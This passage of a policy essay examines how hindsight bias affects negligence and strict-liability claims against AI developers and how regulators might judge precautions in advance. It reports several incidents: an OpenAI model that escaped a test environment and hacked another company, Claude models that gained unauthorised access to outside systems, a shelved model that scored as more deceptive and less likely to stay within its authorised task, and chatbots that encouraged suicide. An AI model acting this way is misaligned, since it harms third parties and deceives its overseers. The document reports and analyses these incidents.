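If a model actively encouraged a user's suicide or endorsed a psychotic user's delusions, Ramakrishnan would let the jury in a negligence case infer from that behaviour alone that the developer was careless. A stronger version would require the developer to prove that it had been careful. The proposal extends *res ipsa loquitur*, the doctrine that applies when surgeons leave sponges inside patients. He is also open to strict product liability limited to misbehaviour this serious.

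Ramakrishnan's proposal removes one source of hindsight bias, because the plaintiff no longer has to find a cheap precaution that would have prevented the accident. But someone still has to distinguish a malfunction from a reasonable answer that turned out badly. Ramakrishnan would not hold a developer automatically liable for a plausible diagnosis that proved wrong, but after a patient has died, such a diagnosis can look like an obvious blunder. Showing the conversation to experts who don't know the outcome would help with this too.

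In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) is more concerned about cases that never reach a jury. In states such as New York, a judge may look closely at the facts when deciding whether the defendant owed the victim a duty of care. Abungu imagines a hospital's AI agent that wrongly gives a heart patient low priority for surgery, and the patient dies. The developer could argue that nobody could have foreseen this particular scheduling error, and the judge might dismiss the case. Abungu wants courts deciding duty to treat personal injury from an autonomous agent's misuse, misalignment or malfunction as foreseeable. He argues that developers chose designs that perform well but are hard to predict, so they should not be able to use that unpredictability as a defense.

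A category this broad leaves little room for hindsight bias, because a judge could have called it foreseeable before anyone was hurt. In the experiment on German judges, too, hindsight mainly affected views of the particular harm. But Abungu's reform would send more cases to jurors, who would consider breach knowing about the death. He would keep that stage as it is, with jurors examining the particular facts, because he thinks it already gives both sides a fair chance. The experiments on hindsight give reason to doubt that. If courts adopt his rule for duty, the warnings and special verdict forms that help jurors judge care fairly will matter more.

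In *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*, Choi (2024) wants courts to examine what the people who designed, tested and maintained a system did. He thinks the customary standard that courts have traditionally applied to doctors may suit AI. Under that standard, a developer is not careless if it follows an established school of practice, even one that other experts reject. This leaves less room for hindsight, as Rachlinski argued about doctors. The protection is weaker for practices so bad that a court needs no expert to condemn them, because an accident can make many practices seem that bad. Choi recommends compiling lists of the worst practices, as organisations have begun to do in cybersecurity. Such a list would help if it were written before the accident.

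Choi also questions what strict liability would achieve. He argues that it gives developers a reason to use what they know about preventing harm, but if they don't know a cheap way to prevent it, strict liability only penalizes them for releasing the system. He acknowledges that people who think AI is not ready for the public may want that penalty. Weil wants it for some models, because the best existing safeguards may not be good enough and the responsible choice may be to wait.

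### Causation and safer designs

Strict liability still requires the plaintiff to prove causation, so OpenAI could still deny in the Raine case that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Strict liability might help the Tumbler Ridge families even less, at least with their complaint that OpenAI failed to call the police. If ChatGPT did not contribute to the shooting, making OpenAI pay for harm that ChatGPT causes would not help them, and they would still have to argue about what OpenAI should have done.

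Strict liability would remove the separate causal question of whether the missing precaution would have worked. Ramakrishnan reports Weil's argument that it is very difficult to prove extra testing would have worked, because nobody can trace how an AI model reached a harmful answer. Ramakrishnan replies that courts often relax the requirement. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a federal appeals court reasoned that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that kind of accident happens, a jury may infer that the negligence caused it. That helps plaintiffs who cannot get better evidence, but it can also compound a mistake, because jurors who exaggerate how likely the accident was will more readily find negligence, and that finding makes causation easier to prove.

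Product liability, which the plaintiffs in San Francisco are also relying on, is often less strict than its name suggests. Ramakrishnan quotes California's standard jury instruction for one kind of design-defect claim. Under it, jurors weigh how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible when the defendant made the product, and what that design's cost and disadvantages would have been. This is close to the Hand formula, except that the defendant must prove that the benefits of its own design outweighed the risks. The safer design is an untaken precaution, so hindsight can inflate jurors' estimate of the probability of harm just as it does in a negligence case. Choi likewise notes that most of product liability law has moved back towards reasonableness.

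The instruction also fits AI badly. If a developer tested a model too briefly, it is unclear what the alternative design would be. Product liability also generally covers only products that a company has sold or distributed, so it would probably not cover the OpenAI model that escaped from a test environment in 2026 and hacked another company, though negligence could.

### Losses larger than the company

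A company cannot pay more than it owns, even if insurance covers part of the loss. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a developer with $5 billion in assets and a possible disaster that would cause $200 billion of harm. He puts the chance of the disaster at 2% if the developer does nothing. The first three columns below use his figures, and the last two follow from them.

| Safety programme | Cost | Chance of disaster | Programme cost plus expected harm | Developer's expected cost if it always has to pay |
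|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $0.4 billion | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but under strict liability the developer would choose the basic one, because it cannot lose more than $5 billion. Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule gives the developer a better incentive, since extra precautions might persuade a jury that it took reasonable care. This holds if the developer expects a jury to accept the advanced programme, because it would then pay $50 million for that programme and avoid liability. But if the jury would accept only the comprehensive programme, the developer would still choose the basic one and risk bankruptcy.

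Hindsight bias could remove even this advantage. A developer may expect jurors to blame it for a $200 billion disaster whatever precautions it took. It would then expect to pay in every case, as under strict liability, and would again choose the basic programme.

Weil proposes two remedies. One is compulsory insurance that increases with a system's dangerous capabilities, so that a developer cannot train or release the system until an insurer has accepted the risk. The insurer would judge the precautions before any accident and would lose its own money if it judged badly. The other is punitive damages after near misses. Weil imagines an AI system that manipulates people into joining a drug trial, and some of them suffer terrible side effects. The company would pay for their injuries and for the risk that a similar system might cause a catastrophe.

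Courts would largely have to guess the size of that second payment. If a $1 trillion catastrophe happens once for every 1,000 near misses, each near miss should cost an extra $1 billion. If it happens once for every 100, the figure is $10 billion. Weil says courts would need better ways to estimate such risks. Until then, jurors who have just heard how a system deceived people could easily exaggerate what it might have done next.

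Courts would also have to look for untaken precautions when deciding punitive damages under Weil's proposal. Replying to a reader of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he explained that he would allow these damages only to the extent that the most cost-effective measures against the smaller harm would also have reduced the risk of catastrophe. Otherwise, developers might prevent embarrassing near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. The limit is sensible, but a court applying it would have to decide after the accident which measures had been the most cost-effective.

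### Why a developer might prefer not to know

Liability can also discourage developers from finding out how dangerous their systems are. Ramakrishnan warns that investigating a risk lets a company cite the work as proof of care, but also gives plaintiffs evidence that the company knew about the danger, which can support punitive damages as well as ordinary compensation. The makers of toxic substances have faced the same incentive. Ramakrishnan finds it more worrying with AI because the leading developers have most of the expertise, and the public depends on them to discover the risks.

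The developer in the earlier example faces a possible $20 million accident, whose chance is either 1% or 5% a year. A fix costs $800,000, and a $50,000 test would show which figure is right. Under strict liability, the developer expects to pay $600,000 if it does neither. If it runs the test and installs the fix only when the chance is 5%, it expects to pay $550,000 in all, so it runs the test.

Under negligence, the test costs $50,000 and has an even chance of obliging the developer to buy the fix, for an average total cost of $450,000. Skipping the test costs nothing unless a court later decides that a reasonable developer would have run it. The test therefore pays for itself only if the developer expects courts to decide this in more than three-quarters of the cases that follow an accident. Hindsight bias further weakens the incentive to test if jurors treat even a reassuring result as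 proof that the developer knew the accident could happen. If they always did so, the test would be worth running only if the developer expected to lose about 92% of cases without it.

This example favours strict liability, but Ramakrishnan thinks it would only partly solve the problem. Proof that a company knew about a danger would still raise punitive damages, and probably awards for pain and suffering. Test results could also help plaintiffs prove that the system caused their injuries. The punitive damages Weil proposes could strengthen the incentive to stay ignorant, because a company's own estimate of a catastrophic risk would be some of the best evidence of how much it should pay.

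Strict liability might even encourage developers to release models in ways that leave less evidence. When people use a model through a company's own service, the company can keep logs that show who used it for a cyberattack. If the company instead publishes the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, anyone can run a copy privately, and victims may never learn which model the attacker used. Under negligence, a company that chose the riskier release without good reason might be held liable for that choice. Strict liability would not discourage the choice in the same way, because the company pays only if the victims can trace the harm to its model.

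There are two good replies to the warning about records. Developers need many of the same tests to make a product that works, and the records can help them in court. In its answer to the Raines, OpenAI relied on its testing of GPT-4o, including tests related to users' mental health. A developer with no test records would have had to explain why it had not tested. These replies are stronger for common failures that customers would notice anyway than for rare dangers to other people, which a company can ignore for years without losing sales.

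Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could give developers a financial reason to look for risks and disclose incidents. A developer found liable for an injury might owe extra damages if it had not taken reasonable steps to discover and disclose the incident, or had not hired independent investigators to look for that kind of risk. A court can check whether a company hired investigators without estimating how likely the accident was, so hindsight has little effect on that judgment.

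He also raises the possibility of penalizing a developer that causes a catastrophe and lacked a safeguard that a comparable company used. That would invite hindsight bias, because lawyers could search every competitor's safeguards for the one that would have stopped the disaster. A legislature could reduce this risk by penalizing only the lack of safeguards on a list published beforehand. Ramakrishnan doubts that any change to liability would be enough. He wants government officials or independent experts to have the power to check, before anyone is hurt, that developers are investigating their risks. This could include requiring developers to keep records that fear of lawsuits discourages them from keeping.

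## How can regulators assess precautions before the outcome is known?

Regulators who assess a safeguard before anything has gone wrong avoid hindsight bias, but they have to rely on forecasts. They can check a developer's forecasts only if the developer wrote them down. A useful record would include the possible harm, the safeguards the developer considered, the estimated benefit and full burden of each, the reason for rejecting any of them, and a date or finding that would reopen the decision.

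Suppose a chatbot has a filter that checks each message separately. Its developer worries that dangerous advice can build up over many messages, and considers two ways of checking whole conversations. With invented figures, and counting a serious injury as a $10 million loss, the record might look like this:

| Part of the record | Entry for 1 March 2027 |
|---|---|
| Risk | Over a long conversation, the chatbot gradually encourages a user to do something dangerous |
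| Safeguard A: check every conversation | Would prevent 0.3 serious injuries a year, worth $3 million. Would cost $3 million in computing and interrupt 400,000 harmless conversations, at $2 each |
| Safeguard B: check only conversations in which the filter has flagged a message | Would prevent 0.2 serious injuries a year, worth $2 million. Would cost $0.3 million in computing and interrupt 100,000 harmless conversations, at $2 each |
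| Decision | Add B and reject A. Compared with B, A would prevent another $1 million of harm for another $3.3 million |
| When to reconsider A | On 1 September 2027, or sooner if its extra cost falls below $1 million or staff find a serious case that B missed |

Suppose a developer decides in March to check only flagged conversations, and in May a user comes to harm in a conversation that was never checked. The family's lawyer will say that the developer should have checked every conversation. A reviewer can use the record of the March decision to see what the developer compared and ask where the figures came from. If staff had read a large sample of unflagged conversations to estimate the extra benefit of checking them all, rejecting that option was probably reasonable. If somebody chose the figure to justify rejecting it, the record is evidence against the developer. In either case, the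 developer should reconsider the option immediately after the injury.

A regulator with many such records can also use accidents to check a developer's forecasts without singling out one decision. Suppose a developer has recorded 100 unrelated risks and given each a 2% chance of causing an accident this year. If those estimates are right, about two accidents would be normal, and eight or more would happen only about once in 1,000 years. After eight accidents, the regulator could fairly conclude that the developer underestimates risks, even if it couldn't tell which of the eight estimates had been careless.

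In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) recommend that the next version of the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide from the US standards agency NIST, require developers to document how they trade off one risk against another and why. Their model is nuclear power, where they think careful records can reduce an operator's liability as well as its risks. Fear of lawsuits may still discourage some developers from keeping such records, so a regulator would probably have to require them.

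### What current rules require

California's SB 53 applies to developers of the most capable models and took effect in January 2026. According to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the law requires developers to publish safety frameworks and transparency reports, and it protects whistleblowers. The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that a company must describe in its framework how it identifies, assesses and mitigates catastrophic risks. The company may remove trade secrets from the published version but must keep the full text for five years, and that text could help an investigator later.

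The law doesn't require a developer to list the safeguards it rejected or estimate the burden each one would have placed on users. It also covers only catastrophes, meaning single incidents that contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's decisions about how ChatGPT should answer a suicidal teenager, or when to call the police about one user, would normally fall outside it.

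New York's RAISE Act will apply from 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk says it will require disclosures, detailed risk management documents and reports of safety incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed an amended version in March 2026 that closely follows California's law (Cooley, *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover*, 2026). The amendments cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*). The heaviest duties apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, for which that maximum would be less than 0.2% of a year's revenue.

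New York could still require better records than California does. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) says the act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to write rules. The department might use that power to require an account of rejected safeguards, at least for catastrophic risks.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models comes closer to a full decision record. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models that pose a "systemic risk", a category that by default includes any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations. Before releasing such a model, a company must send the EU's AI Office a report that explains why it considers the risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions would undermine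 that reasoning.

| Part of the record | California's SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Catastrophes | Weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and others the company identifies |
| Safeguards adopted | Yes, in general terms | Yes, with their limitations |
| Safeguards rejected, and why | No | No |
| Burden on users | No | No |
| What reopens the question | Yearly review and the company's own criteria | Conditions stated in the report, and regular updates for the most capable models |

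These rules would therefore give a court or regulator fairly good evidence of what a developer feared and did, but much less evidence of whether it had a good reason to leave out a precaution, which is what most negligence claims are about.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive proposes stronger legislation that would require companies to assess the risks each time they begin training a new frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would also test the models, and the government could follow a defined procedure to block any that posed an unacceptable risk. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) supports these proposals on behalf of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, but expects decisions to block a model to depend on disputed judgments because the science of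 risk assessment is still immature. Regulators who assess precautions before the outcome is known would avoid hindsight bias but still face that uncertainty.

### Protection for developers who meet a standard

Developers would have more reason to follow a standard if doing so protected them in court. Since 2018, Ohio has given companies a defence to negligence claims over data breaches if their security programme reasonably conformed to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. Kierans and colleagues suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers and that a cap on liability could encourage them to apply. They cite the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits what American nuclear operators pay after an accident.

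The value of such protection depends on what developers must do to get it. The RISE Act, a bill that Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in 2025, would protect developers from some lawsuits over AI tools that doctors, lawyers and other professionals use. In return, developers would have to publish documents about the model, including its known failures. A developer with a poor safeguard could meet that condition by describing the safeguard honestly.

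Standards for AI can also go out of date quickly. Classifiers became so much cheaper to run between early 2025 and early 2026 that a standard excusing developers from using one could soon have protected developers who carelessly left it out. Ohio gives companies a year to adapt after a framework is revised, which may be too long for AI.

Frequent revision also creates a problem when developers write the standard themselves. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists updates to the company's thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. New evidence can justify changing a threshold, but a company can also change one because its next model is about to cross it. A regulator could more easily tell which reason applied if the company had to date each change, explain it, and say which existing models would have crossed the old threshold.

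Another objection is that fixed standards reward paperwork. SB 53 requires a company to follow the framework it publishes, so a company can lower its risk of a violation by promising less. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the critic Nathan Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main safety policy, and that this framework contains no binding provisions on the company's internal use of models. Amodei defended the arrangement as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair concern in a field that changes this quickly, but a framework that permits almost anything gives a court no standard to apply.

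Kierans and colleagues cite research by Juraku and Sugawara, who found that Japanese nuclear regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Companies followed the formal procedures while serious safety problems persisted. The surgical checklist in Ontario may have failed for a similar reason.

A regulator can reduce this problem by testing safeguards as well as reading about them. For the chatbot in the example, the regulator could run several hundred long scripted conversations, half dangerous and half harmless, without warning the developer, and compare the results with the developer's record. Any legal protection should also depend on those results.

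### Assessments made before any catastrophe

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports before any catastrophe has happened. The August report presents its argument about misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend) as numbered claims followed by a list of limitations, so an outsider can reject one step without rejecting the whole argument. In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and weren't confident that the company's methods would have detected a higher risk.

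A review after the fact might easily have missed that weakness, because no catastrophe occurred and someone judging Anthropic by the outcome would probably have concluded that its safeguards were adequate. METR could criticise them without waiting for a more capable model to defeat them. It has also criticised an argument before Anthropic had finished revising it. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and then published an updated review that anticipated changes to the report.

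Jurkovic and colleagues call their October review relatively lightweight, and they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that the company has since begun giving a METR team access like an employee's, and that evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess.

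METR had much more access for two reports it published in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so the public can't check much of the reasoning. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. That may justify withholding the evidence from competitors, but not from a regulator or court that can keep it confidential.

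In September 2026, OpenAI made a costlier judgment, without a catastrophe to learn from, when it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model was due to power ChatGPT and OpenAI's coding tool, Codex, the following month. According to *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026), it did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations of whether it stayed within its authorised task and reported what it had done.

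The drawbacks of shelving GPT-6.1 Astra were obvious at once. OpenAI had built a model it couldn't sell, and customers had to wait until November for GPT-6.2 Astra. Nobody will ever see the harm that the decision prevented. Suppose GPT-6.1 Astra had a 3% chance of causing a serious accident. In 97 cases out of 100, a release would have gone well and the decision to shelve it would have looked timid. In the other three, people would have called the two test results an unmistakable warning. To judge the decision fairly, a regulator would need to know what minimum scores OpenAI had set before it ran the tests, and how often other models that failed those tests had caused trouble.

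Anthropic's training delay raises the same difficulty. Lotz (2026) reported it on 30 November in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. In *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, StanislavKrym (2026) quotes Amodei as saying that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. No incident prompted the delay, and Amodei called it "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

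The AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the six weeks. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continued during the delay, so Anthropic could still find better methods. Anthropic is also experimenting with a 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research. By contrast, the group predicts that this wait would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks if Anthropic kept it up throughout the period of fastest progress.

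These estimates are useful because the group made them before anyone knew what the new model could do. But two or three days is a poor measure of the delay's full benefit. Amodei said the delay was meant to improve security and alignment, and six weeks of that work might prevent a theft of the model's weights even if dangerous capabilities arrived almost as soon as they would have without the delay. Anthropic could make the benefit easier to assess by recording which weaknesses it meant to fix and testing in January whether it had fixed them.

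### Reviewing an incident without the outcome

After an incident, investigators can hide the outcome from reviewers, as a court can from an expert witness. They can also mix the developer's file from before the incident with files from similar developers that had no incident. If every file came from a disaster, reviewers would soon learn to look for someone to blame, much as mock jurors imagined severe damage when nobody had described it.

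A radiology study illustrates how much hindsight can matter. In 1993 Jennifer Harvey and colleagues studied earlier mammograms of 73 women later diagnosed with breast cancer. Radiologists who knew about the cancer found signs of it in 75% of the earlier films, while those who didn't know found signs in 41%. A patient's lawyer could therefore have pointed to a visible sign in many cases where a radiologist would probably have missed it in ordinary work. But the blind readings would also have supported some patients' complaints, because those radiologists found signs without the benefit of hindsight.

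In auditing, reviewers can find fault without waiting for a disaster. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees auditors in the United States, inspects selected audits whether or not the client has gone bankrupt. It reported that in 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board picks some audits because they look risky, so the figure overstates how common such failures are.

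Suppose reviewers read files from ten developers, including one whose chatbot contributed to a death. If they judge only that company and one other careless for lacking the safeguard, the criticism is probably sound. If they judge none of the ten careless, the company's critics are probably relying on hindsight. If they judge all ten careless, the whole industry may be careless, as Learned Hand thought the tug owners were.

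This method works only if the files are complete and reviewers don't recognise the case, so it works better for the many smaller incidents that never make the news than for one like the Tumbler Ridge shooting. A developer shouldn't benefit from having kept no file, and reviewers could treat the lack of any recorded decision as a failing in itself.

### Near misses

The aviation industry learned from a crash that reporting near misses is valuable. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia after the pilots and controllers had understood an approach clearance differently. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made almost the same mistake at the same place and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots but had no regular way to warn pilots at other airlines.

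Since 1976, NASA has collected confidential reports from pilots, controllers and others for the Federal Aviation Administration. Staff remove the names, and a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. The reports are valuable evidence of which hazards were foreseeable, because people write them before anyone knows which problem will cause a death. They are less useful for estimating probability, since a rise in reports may mean only that people have become more willing to file them.

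People also tend to take the wrong lesson from a near miss. In experiments that Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley published in 2008, participants rated managers of an unmanned space mission. A manager whose mission escaped failure by luck was rated about as highly as one whose mission simply succeeded, and well above one whose mission failed after the same decisions. A regulator who receives a near-miss report should therefore ask what would have happened with slightly worse luck.

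Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Preparing transcripts for outside review by METR led it to discover the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

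The account also shows why a regulator shouldn't rely on the developer's interpretation alone. Calvin, in a criticism that Mowshowitz reproduces, says that Anthropic told Congress the incidents were best explained by the configuration error rather than misaligned goals, and that it later retreated from that position. The facts about the incidents were useful under either explanation.

Current law does little to encourage such reports. California's SB 53 requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, according to the Legislature's analysis of the bill. But most of these incidents involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. Anthropic's four incidents would probably not have required a report.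 A rule modelled on aviation reporting could cover them and promise that a prompt report would not lead to a fine.

### Imagining failure in advance

A developer can look for dangers before even a near miss has occurred. In a premortem, a technique that the psychologist Gary Klein popularised, a team imagines that its project has already failed badly, and each member writes down why. People explain an event more readily once they treat it as certain, and the exercise deliberately uses this tendency, which also underlies hindsight bias.

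The evidence for premortems is encouraging but limited. In 1989 Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington found that people gave more reasons for an event when they regarded it as certain than when it was only possible. Klein later wrote that this makes people 30% better at correctly identifying reasons for future outcomes, but Mitchell and her colleagues didn't test whether the reasons were correct. In 2010 Beth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins had 178 students evaluate a university's plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem reduced the students' confidence in the plan more than listing its pros and cons did, but that is useful only if they had been overconfident.

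Developers should therefore use a premortem to find risks and candidate safeguards, but base their probability estimates on tests and past incidents. Otherwise the vivid story of a failure could inflate the estimates, just as a real accident does. Before releasing the chatbot in the example, the developer could ask half the team to imagine that it had contributed to a user's death, and the other half to imagine that doctors, novelists and distressed teenagers had stopped using it because it kept interrupting them. Each group would then explain how this had happened. The first group would probably propose checking every conversation, and the second would identify many of the burdens of doing so.
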